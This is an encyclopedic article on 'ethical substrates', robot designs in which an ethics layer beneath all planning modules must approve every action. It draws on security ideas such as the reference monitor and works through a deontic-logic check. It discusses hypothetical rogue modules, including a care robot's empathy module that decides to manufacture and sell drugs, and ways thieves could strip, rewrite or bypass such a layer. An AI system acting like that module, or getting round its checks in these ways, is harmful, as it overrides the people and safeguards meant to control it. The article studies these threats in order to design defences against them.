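# Ethical substrates: robot designs in which an ethics layer guards the machine against its own higher-level modules

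## How robot software is layered, and where an ethics check can sit

An ethical substrate is a layer of robot software that sits between the programs that plan a robot's behaviour and the machinery that carries it out, and it must approve every action. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) proposed requiring one in every robot operating system. They worried that ethical controls placed among the planning programs are brittle, because a new program that makes bad decisions can bypass them and a thief can delete them. The proposal comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral rules into machines, but it is mainly a claim about how to arrange software, and computer security has dealt with such claims since the early 1970s.

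### From a goal to a motor

In a hospital robot that carries medicine to patients, for example, the higher-level modules are removable programs that plan, reason or converse. They reach the sensors and motors through the robotic substrate, the base software beneath them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord liken this substrate to ROS, the Robot Operating System, a set of tools that many research robots use to pass messages between programs.

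*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) gives an example in which a planning module sets a long-term goal, "Deliver package to room 221". The software breaks the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door, and breaks each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist joint. The request to turn the wrist then typically goes as a message to the base software, whose driver for that joint converts the requested angle into an electrical command. A sensor reports the joint's actual angle, and the base software corrects the command until the two angles match. A checkpoint is possible because the planning module can only send requests and cannot control the motor directly.

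The request loses information as it passes down through the layers. Whether the robot should open the door depends on who is behind it and what the package holds, but a command to turn a wrist joint forty degrees includes none of that. A check placed low down can therefore intercept every request but has little to judge it by, unless another part of the software supplies the context. Vanderelst and Winfield address this by giving the check its own model of the robot's controller, so that it can work out which motions a goal will produce and simulate the result before the robot moves.

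Goals, tasks and actions correspond roughly to the layers of the three-layer architecture, which *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) called the de facto standard for robot control. The deliberator does slow work such as planning a route. The sequencer picks which simple behaviour to run next, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway, and responds when one fails. The controller runs those behaviours as tight loops from sensor to motor. Stored information can become outdated, so the controller keeps almost none. The sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the deliberator also holds predictions about the future.

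The layers also differ in speed, which makes an ethics check hard to place. Each pass through the controller's loop must finish within a short, fixed time, while the deliberator may take so long that the robot has changed behaviour several times before the answer arrives. A check that makes the final decision on the robot's actions has to sit near the controller, but if it weighs consequences or searches for a proof, it does the kind of work Gat assigns to the deliberator.

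Simpler checks avoid the problem. Gat's robot Alfred was a cylinder a foot across with a ring of twelve sonars. Its controller always ran a safety routine that stopped the robot for an obstacle close ahead, slowed it for one further off, and backed it up after a forward collision. All of Alfred's primitive behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code. But the routine dealt only with obstacles and collisions, not with whether a delivery was a good idea.

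Layering by itself also does not keep a bad program out. Gat designed a special language to make controller code follow the rules of its layer, but he judged its enforcement "far from perfect" and went back to ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline". One of Alfred's behaviours, wandering, ran as controller code even though Gat said it belonged in the sequencer. Such boundaries help honest programmers organise their work, but they would not stop a hostile module from writing directly to the controller.

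### Which layer has the last word

A robot can have a low layer that never stops running and still let higher layers overrule it. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) presents a system built this way, called the subsumption architecture. Its lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the third makes it explore. Further layers are meant to build maps and carry out plans. Each layer is a network of small state machines joined by wires, and a higher layer takes control by replacing the signal on a lower layer's wire with its own. Because the lower layer keeps running, the robot still behaves sensibly, at a lower level of competence, if the higher layer produces nothing in time.

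An ethical substrate needs the reverse, a lower layer that higher layers cannot override. Suppose the hospital robot had a subsumption design, with "do not enter the isolation ward" as its lowest layer. A delivery module added later could replace that layer's "stop" signal with "go" without any break-in, because the design lets higher layers replace signals from lower ones. This is not a flaw in Brooks's robots, because he wanted machines that kept working in cluttered rooms, and the same designers wrote every layer.

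The override rule also drew complaints on purely engineering grounds. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with subsumption: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." In Tooth and Rocky III, two small robots of the period, higher layers instead gave lower ones input or advice. A lower layer can ignore advice, and an ethical substrate must be able to do this.

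### Four places for a check

Ethics checks can sit inside each module, supplied by the module's maker. The maker is well placed to write them because the module's own code holds the goal and the reasons for it. But if the hospital buys a conversation module from a company with no expertise in ethics, it gets only the safeguards that company thought of, and anyone who later replaces the module also replaces its checks.

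An ethics check can sit beside the controller. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the idea of an ethical governor, a component that evaluates a plan before execution and prohibits it if it breaks an ethical constraint. Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer is similar. The controller sends it a proposed behaviour, and the layer sends back a signal that prohibits or enforces that behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a separate layer can be standard across robots, open to independent testing, and able to explain a refusal afterwards. They also want users to be able to switch between versions of the layer, which would help a hospital whose wards have different needs but could also help an intruder. If the controller can still command the motors directly, a faulty or hostile controller can bypass the layer.

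**Beneath all modules.** The ethics check can sit in the only path from the modules to the robot's body, so that it applies whether or not a module calls it. The 2015 Ethical Substrate Requirement prescribes this placement. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* defines a robot abstractly as a robotic substrate *rs* that nobody can remove or modify and on which people can install modules *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ. The definition stipulates that *rs* can't be changed, but in a real robot the substrate is a set of files on a storage chip, and some mechanism has to keep people from rewriting them.

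An ethics check can sit in hardware. A circuit can cap a motor's force or cut its power, as an emergency stop button does. Software cannot easily alter such a circuit, but the circuit can enforce only coarse limits, such as keeping the robot's arm from striking a patient hard. It cannot distinguish a sedative from a painkiller. A designer may therefore want to use hardware to protect a software check rather than replace it.

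### The reference monitor

The same problem arose in computer security when people with different clearances began to share one machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) examined the threat from a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at forbidden data. He described a remedy called the reference monitor, in which a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. On the hospital robot, the route planner's row might allow "drive" under the wheel motors and nothing under the medicine drawer.

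Anderson set three conditions on the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson counts both alteration by program and alteration by hand.
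- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that the first condition holds.

His example of failure was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement off. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

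The first two conditions, complete mediation and tamper resistance, are separate properties, though arguments about robot ethics tend to treat them as one. Complete mediation means that every request must pass the check before it reaches the actuators. The term comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, where it covers every access to every object. Tamper resistance means that those whom the check constrains cannot alter, remove or replace it. A hospital robot could have either property without the other. Its check might examine every command but be stored in an ordinary file that any technician can overwrite. Or the check might run on a sealed chip that the software consults only about medicines, while anyone can command the wheels. Putting an ethics layer beneath the modules can provide complete mediation if there is no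 other path to the motors, but it does not prevent someone with access to the storage chip from altering the layer.

The third condition matters because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, normal use does not exercise improper paths, so errors that open such paths go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Their remedy is line-by-line inspection of a small and simple design. This condition is hard for an ethics check to meet. A reference monitor can consult a table to see whether a program may use a device, but an ethics check has to establish what an action amounts to in the circumstances, which takes more rules and much more knowledge about the world. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) grants that logic-based methods give strong theoretical guarantees of ethical correctness, but warns that they may scale poorly and make limited use of contextual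 data. Verified kernels, which are operating-system cores with mathematical proofs of certain properties, partly inspired the 2015 proposal, but those proofs do not cover the ethics code that runs on the kernel.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access by default and granting it only in cases the mechanism identifies. Designers applying this to a robot must decide whether the motors stop when the ethics check crashes (failing closed) or keep running unchecked (failing open). Security engineers usually prefer failing closed, but a robot that goes limp while lifting a patient can do harm.

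Anderson acknowledged that the idea assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the hardware works, communications are secure and physical security is adequate. The last assumption is more reasonable for a computer in a locked room than for a robot that moves around a hospital.

### Five ways things go wrong

**A well-meant module gives bad advice.** Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine a healthcare robot with a new empathy module, which concludes that making and selling an illegal drug would help a dying patient's family. The module is poorly suited to the job, but nobody has attacked the robot. Complete mediation helps here only if the ethics layer has the rules and knowledge to recognise the request as forbidden.

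**Someone tampers with a module.** In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) say that the ethical substrate protects the base software from "rogue modules", a term that covers both tampered and faulty modules. An attacker is harder to guard against than a fault, because an attacker can try different requests until one passes, or split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

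Someone could remove the ethics layer. The 2015 chapter gives the example of a military robot whose ethical controls all sit above the operating system. Terrorists steal the robot and discard the controls. Complete mediation can't prevent misuse after that, because the layer that checked the commands is gone. Protection then depends on whether the motors will still run without that layer.

**Someone alters the ethics layer itself.** The layer keeps its authority, but its rules now serve another purpose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) warns that an ethical robot can easily become a competitive or even manipulative one. Altering the layer can be worse than removing it if the layer can enforce actions as well as block them, because whoever rewrites the rules then controls the robot.

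**The information is false.** Even an intact check can approve a harmful action if it relies on wrong facts about the world. Alfred's sonar pulses sometimes glanced off a smooth wall, which made a near wall seem distant, and the robot steered towards it. Gat programmed the robot to reject any reading much longer than the last known distance, and to stop after two metres without a valid reading. The facts behind moral judgements are harder to cross-check. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that the case studies for Arkin's governor, which he designed for autonomous weapons, assumed accurate identification of targets and supplied the relevant information in advance. The hospital robot would have to rely on patient records, cameras and reports from other machines. Bringsjord and colleagues regard contradictions among such reports as virtually guaranteed,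 and in their 2021 paper they try to enable a machine to weigh the competing arguments before it recommends an action.

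## The 2015 proposal to put ethics in the robot's operating system

The proposal comes from a chapter by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord in *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015), which Springer published after a two-day workshop in Vienna. They claim that ethical control of robots will be "dangerously brittle" at best unless engineers build it into the operating system. Trappl, the book's editor, asks where a designer who builds on ROS should put an ethical system. He writes that one could argue the only right place is between the sensors and actuators on one side and any higher-level cognitive system on the other, and he refers readers to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord for the argument. Their chapter supports its claim with two invented stories, an analogy with cars and a small demonstration in logic, but includes no test on a robot.

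### The care robot and the stolen robot

The longer story takes place in 2084. A financial collapse in the early 2040s has wrecked the old medical systems, and cheap robots now provide most of the care. Most of them are run by a company called Illium Health. One class of its robots, THEM, looks after the terminally ill. An internal study finds that these robots' lack of deep empathy is shortening patients' lives, which hurts Illium's profits, so the company buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up. Illium's chief robotics officer decides that COLT poses no ethical or physical risk and quickly approves it. Illium's robots no longer have the software that once regulated such machines with deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. That software was expensive, and the collapse led to its removal.

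A robot with COLT installed then cares for patient 841, a historian in his forties who has leukaemia and at most three months to live. His six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets when he dies. The robot finds a recording of an old television drama among his belongings, in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is also the right course for 841 and instructs the robot to follow it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a variant in a footnote, in which COLT gets round the law by inventing a new drug that is just as addictive but not yet illegal.

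The other story, about the stolen military robot, is only a few sentences long. NATO has given all its military robots excellent ethical controls above the operating system. A well-funded terrorist organisation steals one of the robots and discards its ethical controls.

### Two futures and a requirement

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the stories to contrast two ways of building robots. In Future 1, the robotic substrate has no ethical reasoning of its own, only a few simple rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun at a person. COLT's plan, which by now includes selling the drug to recovering addicts in Illium's care, breaks none of these rules. In Future 2, the robotic substrate contains a deep ethical reasoning system, the ethical substrate, which must approve every action the robot plans, including those that originate in modules written after the robot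 left the factory.

Future 1 has a weak and a strong version, and only the strong one allows a fair comparison. Both stories use the weak version, in which the sophisticated controls are gone and almost any ethics layer would be an improvement. The chapter's diagram shows the strong version, in which the modules have their own safeguards. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that Future 1 at its best is the approach of *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), which they describe as checking whether individual modules are ethically unproblematic. That approach was also meant for hospital and battlefield robots, so Bringsjord is arguing here against a design he helped propose.

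In their one-sentence Ethical Substrate Requirement (ESR), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord demand that every robot operating system include an ethical substrate "positioned between lower-level sensors and actuators and any higher-level ...". They apply this even to higher-level systems designed to enforce ethics. The verified kernel seL4 and the security mechanisms of ordinary operating systems, which apply to all applications alike, partly inspired the requirement.

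The ESR specifies where the substrate goes but not what its rules should be. This may be deliberate, since no single set of rules would suit every robot. Trappl notes that a companion for an older person needs a different ethical system from a self-driving car, whose user sits inside it. He suggests that assistive robots could follow the four principles of medical ethics: respecting the person's autonomy, doing good, doing no harm, and sharing benefits and burdens fairly. A manufacturer that sells one operating system for many kinds of robot would therefore have to let someone choose or adjust the rules.

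Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the substrate should also "ideally" certify that adding, deleting or updating a module does not violate a set of minimal ethical conditions. Later in the chapter they treat this certification as part of the ESR itself. With such a check, the robot could reject COLT at installation instead of catching its requests one by one. Deletions need a check too, because a hospital could make its robot dangerous by removing, say, a module that looks up patients' allergies. Updates also need one, because an update can turn a module that passed the check into one that would fail it.

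The chapter does not settle who may change the ethical substrate itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general difficulty with an imaginary user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must ask whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, a hospital will want to correct mistakes in a robot's ethics layer, but an intruder can try to use any procedure that lets staff rewrite the rules.

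### The argument for going beneath the modules

The chapter's case for the ESR has four steps, though the authors do not number them:

1. The companies that make modules have neither the expertise nor a business reason to build in general ethical judgement.
2. The safeguards that they do build in miss situations for which nobody wrote them.
3. If people can remove a robot's ethical controls and still have a usable robot, some of them will.
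4. The check therefore has to lie beneath the modules, in the operating system.

The point about expertise is convincing. A start-up that specialises in simulating emotions probably doesn't employ people who can formalise medical ethics, and one specialist team writing a general check makes more sense than hundreds of module makers each attempting their own.

The point about motive is weaker, because it also applies to the makers of operating systems. In *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, Cynthia Irvine notes how few secure systems existed a quarter of a century after Anderson described how to build them. She blames customers who accept insecure products because they know no better, and managers who won't pay for security that the market doesn't demand. The US government's catalogue of security controls now includes the reference monitor,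 with all three of Anderson's conditions, and calls it a key component of an operating system. But CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces the entry, shows it in none of the catalogue's baselines, the standard sets of controls that organisations start from. If market pressure keeps module makers from investing in ethics, it will probably do the same to companies that sell robot operating systems. Someone would therefore have to enforce the ESR, by law or as a condition of purchase, but the chapter doesn't specify who.

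*Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, an article from the authors' university, Rensselaer, describes a case that illustrates the claim that local safeguards leave gaps. A robot medic is taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a fractured femur. Without traction the internal bleeding could kill him, but traction will cause him intense pain, and stopping will delay the delivery. A delivery module's safeguards might cover dropped packages and wrong addresses but are unlikely to cover this situation. Bringsjord says that "no finite ruleset created ahead of time by humans" can anticipate every scenario in war.

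His comment applies equally to rules in the operating system. An ethical substrate does have an advantage over a safeguard inside a module, because it can take into account the information and goals of all the modules. It can therefore reveal a conflict that no single module contains, as in the chapter's logical demonstration. But the substrate still needs grounds for refusing an action. If its only relevant rule forbids illegal acts, it will stop COLT from making methamphetamine but let it make the new drug in the footnote. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's remedy is a substrate that reasons from principles instead of just consulting a list. How well that works depends on the quality of the reasoning, which the substrate's position doesn't improve.

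The substrate could also refuse too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord find it very hard to deny that human moral reasoning has a strong emotional component, including empathy, and they call their approach "admittedly deficient" because their logics don't provide for emotion. This matters for the COLT module, which Illium bought because robots without empathy were shortening patients' lives. An ethics layer that can't represent empathy may have trouble telling COLT's good advice from its bad advice.

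### The speed limiter

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord base their claim that people will remove removable controls on a comparison with cars. They imagine a car that infallibly protects its occupants as long as it stays under a certain speed. That protection is of limited value if the driver can disable the speed limiter and still drive the car. Many real cars have such limiters, and instructions for disabling them are on the Internet. The two expect someone to strip a military robot of its ethics, since people would see far more value in that than in driving very fast.

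The history of speed limiters on American lorries supports part of this. In the Federal Register (2016), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration proposed to require limiters on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds. They estimated that a limit of 65 miles per hour would save between 63 and 214 lives a year. NHTSA was concerned about tampering but tentatively decided not to require tamper-resistant limiters, although the corresponding United Nations regulation does. It cited the cost to manufacturers and doubted that it could write an objective standard that would be effective against the various methods of tampering. A speed limiter enforces only a single number, so a standard for protecting a whole ethics layer will be harder to write.

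NHTSA proposed to make changes visible instead. Inspectors could read the current setting and the last two changes, with dates and times, through the vehicle's diagnostic port, and a companion rule would require haulage companies to keep the limiter in force. Saltzer and Schroeder call this approach compromise recording and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but can't hide the damage. It may work on a haulage company, which has to face inspectors, but it wouldn't stop terrorists with a stolen robot.

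The lorries also show that putting a control at a low level doesn't ensure that it stays switched on. The agencies withdrew their speed limiter proposal in July 2025, mainly because they considered the safety case too uncertain. In the withdrawal notice, FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), they say that all recently manufactured heavy vehicles already have a speed limiter in the form of the engine control unit. This computer sits between the driver's pedal and the engine, much as an ethical substrate would sit between the modules and the motors. The driver can't override a limit set there by pressing the pedal harder, but the vehicle's operator decides whether to set one.

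Some operators choose to limit their vehicles' speed. Coach USA, a bus company, told the agencies in 2016 that it had limited its buses to 68 miles per hour for about ten years. About a quarter of 332,530 vehicles built in 2010 and 2011 left the factory with a limit of 65, by far the most common setting, according to the Federal Register. Limits save fuel, and the companies presumably also want fewer crashes. So people sometimes keep controls they could remove. A hospital that fears lawsuits may want to keep its robots' ethics layer, but a thief would want to remove it.

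The analogy also points to a remedy other than depth. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object to a limiter that someone can disable "without compromising the overall usability of the vehicle". By that standard, a well-protected robot would not work without its ethics layer. A designer could try to achieve this by making the motor controllers obey only commands that the ethics layer has approved and cryptographically signed. Placing the layer beneath the modules is not enough, because a thief may be able to delete the layer and connect the modules directly to the software below.

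### Which protection each robot needs

Placing the check beneath the modules can ensure that every action passes through it (complete mediation), but can't protect the check itself from being altered (tamper resistance). The two stories differ in which of these properties the robot needs.

Complete mediation is enough to stop COLT, provided that the substrate recognises the plan as forbidden. COLT only sends requests and never tries to edit the ethics layer or switch it off, so the check would work even if the layer had no protection against tampering. In the story's background, however, Illium's robots had lost their earlier ethical controls to cost-cutting. If managers can delete the substrate, they could remove it to save money too. Checking COLT's requests could not prevent this, because the deletion would come from the owner.

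The stolen robot needs both properties. Suppose the thieves delete the modules NATO supplied and install their own targeting module. In Future 1 that is all they have to do. Future 2 is an improvement because the new module's requests still go through the ethical substrate, which can refuse them. The thieves would next attack the substrate. They could overwrite the robot's storage with an operating system that lacks it, or take out the robot's computer and wire their own to the motors. Tamper resistance alone wouldn't be enough either, since an unalterable check is useless if the weapon also responds to commands that bypass it.

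Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rule out these attacks by definition. They write that in Future 2 the re-engineering that was trivial in Future 1 "is simply not possible". This describes the desired result, but the chapter gives no mechanism for achieving it. The check on software changes doesn't provide one, because it only works on changes that go through the robot's own software, and a thief could remove the storage chip and rewrite it on another computer without triggering the check.

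Saltzer and Schroeder describe one such mechanism for an ordinary computer, in which special hardware confines each program to its own region of memory. Only a trusted program called the supervisor can change the boundaries, and the processor uses a single bit to keep track of whether the supervisor is running. An ordinary program can switch that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point. The hardware that separates the programs from one another therefore also protects the supervisor from them. On a robot, this could keep a hostile module from altering the ethical substrate, but it would not stop someone from physically tampering with the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder also extend complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an ethics check could easily be off. If a stolen robot has a maintenance mode that moves its arms before the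 substrate has loaded, the thieves may be able to misuse it without altering anything.

Cryptography can make tampering harder, but the designer has to decide what happens when the robot detects it. On his blog, Winfield suggests putting a robot's ethical rules behind strong encryption, or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. If authentication fails, the robot switches off its explicit ethics and keeps running. This protects against the danger that concerns him, in which an attacker rewrites the rules to make the robot harmful. It would backfire in the NATO story, because the thieves could get a robot without ethics by cutting its connection to the server. A military robot would have to refuse to operate when authentication fails, but then it might stop working for its rightful owners if they lose contact with the server in the field.

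"Not possible" is too high a standard. It is more useful to compare the effort needed to defeat a protection, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the work factor, with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone who types guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. The organisation that steals the NATO robot is well funded, so it should count as the second kind of attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder add that many protections are defeated by indirect attacks, such as a search for programming errors, and that it is very difficult to estimate how long such a search will take.

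### Access and verification

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that they were far from building an ethical substrate when they wrote the chapter. Their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level, so they could only write high-level modules, which a hospital's IT staff or enemy hackers could discard. They say that even perfect modules would have little power if someone disengaged them. They also say that the system they were helping to develop did not meet the ESR, because the robot consulted its ethical reasoning only in situations that seemed ethically charged. They or their colleagues later returned to the idea, and *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) cites both the chapter and a 2018 paper, *Ethical Operating Systems*.

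Outside researchers can design an ethical substrate, but only the manufacturer, or someone it gives access to, can install one in a commercial robot. Anyone who can install it can usually also remove it, so the ESR has to bind the people with access. A manufacturer that opens its operating system to ethics researchers would have to close it again before the robot ships.

The proposal also calls for formal verification of the substrate, which means a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The paper concedes that adding ethics to an operating system will not make this any easier and calls that "an acute understatement". It suggests that the chief obstacle may be that very few people have the training. One source of hope in the paper is a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that turned parts of the work into computer games for people without that training.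 At the time, though, the programme had dealt only with what the paper calls the easier half, writing specifications, and not with proving that programs satisfy them.

Specifying an ethics layer may be at least as hard as proving that its code matches the specification. The designers of a kernel can specify that one program must never write to another's memory, and the meaning is fairly clear. To specify that a robot must never do anything impermissible, designers would first have to define "impermissible" for every situation the robot might face. A proof that the code matches the specification would not show that this definition was right.

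In a footnote, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a way to reduce the amount of code that needs verifying. If a program has to produce a proof for each answer, a second, much smaller program can check the proof, and only the checker needs traditional verification. This would help meet Anderson's condition that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. For an ethical substrate, however, it would work best if the robot had to prove that an action is permissible before carrying it out. Their check instead searches for a contradiction and blocks the action only if it finds one, so a faulty theorem prover that missed a contradiction would let the action through.

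## The logical check, worked through

In their demonstration, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord combine the robot's rules and knowledge with the declarations of its higher-level modules. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tries to derive a contradiction from the combined set. If it finds one, the set has to change before the robot acts. The demonstration involves two modules and about a dozen steps, few enough to check by hand, and some of the steps don't work as printed.

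### Standard deontic logic

The demonstration uses standard deontic logic (SDL), the most cited and studied system of deontic logic according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). SDL starts from ordinary propositional logic, where letters such as p stand for statements and the signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It adds one operator, Ob, and Ob(p) means that p is obligatory. Two abbreviations follow:

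- Im(p), "p is impermissible", stands for Ob(¬p).
- Op(p), "p is optional", stands for ¬Ob(p) ∧ ¬Im(p).

One axiom, Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p), rules out conflicting duties. If the robot must give an injection, it can't also be obligated not to give it. Another axiom, Ob(p → q) → (Ob(p) → Ob(q)), makes q obligatory whenever p → q and p are both obligatory. SDL also treats anything provable from logic alone as obligatory, which sounds odd but keeps the system simple.

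Together, these principles yield the rule that carries obligation across proved implications. If p → q is provable, then so is Ob(p → q), and the axiom about conditionals turns that into Ob(p) → Ob(q). For example, a robot that ought to knock and wait ought to knock. The rule also has odd results, such as the one logicians call Ross's paradox. "The robot delivers the pills" implies "the robot delivers the pills or destroys them", so a duty to deliver the pills implies a duty to deliver or destroy them.

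The 2015 chapter misdescribes two of these principles. Under the axiom against conflicting duties, if something is obligatory, its negation is forbidden, but the chapter says the negation is optional. Im(¬p) expands to Ob(¬¬p), which is equivalent to Ob(p), so if the robot must give the injection, it must not withhold it. A programmer who followed the chapter's wording would list withholding it as a free choice. The chapter also says that obligation passes from p to q when p "causes" q, but the rule requires p → q to be provable by logic alone. The rule does not apply to the claim that selling methamphetamine is illegal, because that is a fact about the law.

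### Four lists for every module

Each module M comes with three lists of states: those declared obligatory, OB(M), optional, OP(M), and forbidden, IM(M). The maker may supply these lists, or a program may construct them. The module also has a knowledge base, KB(M), covering its information and capabilities. The robot has its own knowledge base about the outside world, KB(R), and in Future 2 it also has its own obligations, options and prohibitions.

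Future 1 tests one module at a time. It combines the module's four lists with the robot's knowledge base and asks whether doing something the module declares obligatory, s, would make obligatory something it declares forbidden, p. In symbols, with ⊢ for "prove":

KB(R) ∪ KB(M) ∪ OB(M) ∪ OP(M) ∪ IM(M) ⊢ s → Ob(p)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this is equivalent to asking whether the same premises prove a contradiction, but in SDL it isn't. Suppose a medicine module outputs that the robot must enter a room and must not wake the patient, and the knowledge base contains the rule that if the robot enters, it must wake the patient. The formula above raises an alarm, yet all three statements can be true together if the robot stays outside and violates its duty to enter. A contradiction follows only if someone adds the premise that the robot enters.

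Future 2 pools the robot's knowledge base, its own obligations, options and prohibitions, and the four lists of every module. The test is whether a contradiction follows from this pool. It can catch dangers that arise only when modules work together, but it can also raise false alarms. If a cleaning module lists going into the pharmacy as optional while a medicine module lists it as obligatory, the pool contains both ¬Ob(p) and Ob(p), even though each maker has described its module's job correctly and nobody is in danger. The designer could avoid this by recording whose duty each statement describes, but SDL has no notation for that.

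### From a patient's needs to an illegal act

The chapter's robot has an information-gathering module called GEN and the empathy module COLT from the story of patient 841. COLT declares one obligation, Ob(take-care-of-needs). GEN supplies two facts, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. The pooled premises lead to an illegal act as follows:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
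| 1 | take-care-of-needs | robot's knowledge base |
| 2 | needs-money | GEN |
| 3 | (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) → give-money | robot's knowledge base |
| 4 | give-money | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | give-money → have-money | robot's knowledge base |
| 6 | have-money | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | robot's knowledge base |
| 8 | sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | lines 6 and 7 |
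| 9 | ¬other-legal-activity | GEN |
| 10 | sell-drug | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | sell-drug → illegal-act | robot's knowledge base |
| 12 | illegal-act | lines 10 and 11 |

COLT passes the Future 1 test because, without GEN, the derivation lacks the premise that the patient needs money and never reaches line 4. GEN should pass because it contains facts but no requirement that the robot act on them.

As printed, though, line 1 is already in the robot's own knowledge base, so GEN alone is enough to reach line 12, and the derivation doesn't use COLT's obligation. GEN passes the Future 1 test only because the test leaves out the robot's own prohibitions and GEN declares none. In this version, Future 1 could catch the problem without pooling the modules if each module's test included the robot's prohibitions.

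The example makes the intended point if line 1 comes from COLT, as a record that the robot acts on COLT's demand. Then COLT alone lacks the facts about money, and GEN alone lacks the commitment to meet the patient's needs. Even with the robot's prohibitions included, an illegal act follows only from the premises of both modules combined.

The derivation also depends heavily on line 7, which allows only two ways of getting money. A real care robot might ask a charity or the hospital's social worker. If line 7 listed "ask a charity" and no premise ruled it out, the derivation would stop at line 8.

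### Why breaking a rule is not a contradiction

The pool now contains Im(illegal-act), and illegal-act also follows from it. In SDL both can be true, because people and robots sometimes do what they ought not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle that whatever is obligatory is true "transparently false". Logicians usually take Ob(p) to mean that p holds in every acceptable world, a way things could be in which all of the actual world's obligations are met. An illegal act can therefore happen in the actual world even if it happens in no acceptable one.

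Parent and van der Torre (2017) include violation detection in a list of ten desirable properties for reasoning about norms. A system can't usefully report a violation if its logic treats every violation as a contradiction, so the drug-selling example needs a further step to get from line 12 to a contradiction.

One option is to treat each prohibition as a fact about what will not happen. The designer enters ¬illegal-act, which directly contradicts line 12. This removes the need for the deontic operator, so it suits ordinary theorem provers. The chapter reports a run with SNARK, which, according to SRI's *SNARK*, works mainly by resolution and a related rule called paramodulation. Schulz and Sutcliffe explain that such provers typically translate the problem into clauses, which are lists of alternatives, and try to derive the empty clause. Resolution combines two clauses by cancelling a statement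 in one against its negation in the other.

On the drug-selling premises, resolution can work backwards. Line 11 becomes ¬sell-drug ∨ illegal-act, and cancelling it against ¬illegal-act leaves ¬sell-drug. Line 7 then reduces to ¬have-money ∨ other-legal-activity, and GEN's report in line 9 removes other-legal-activity, leaving ¬have-money. Line 5 then gives ¬give-money, and line 3 gives ¬take-care-of-needs ∨ ¬needs-money. Lines 1 and 2 cancel these two terms, leaving the empty clause after seven cancellations.

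In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues argued against using resolution for this purpose because most people can't read the proofs. They wanted natural deduction, which works more like a mathematician's reasoning, by making an assumption and following its consequences. To explain to a nurse why the robot refused an order, the substrate would have to turn the seven cancellations into something like the table above.

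Treating prohibitions as facts causes trouble once a robot has broken a rule. A record of the violation would put both illegal-act and ¬illegal-act in the pool, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The designer would need to add names and dates, so that the prohibition means only that this robot will commit no illegal act from now on.

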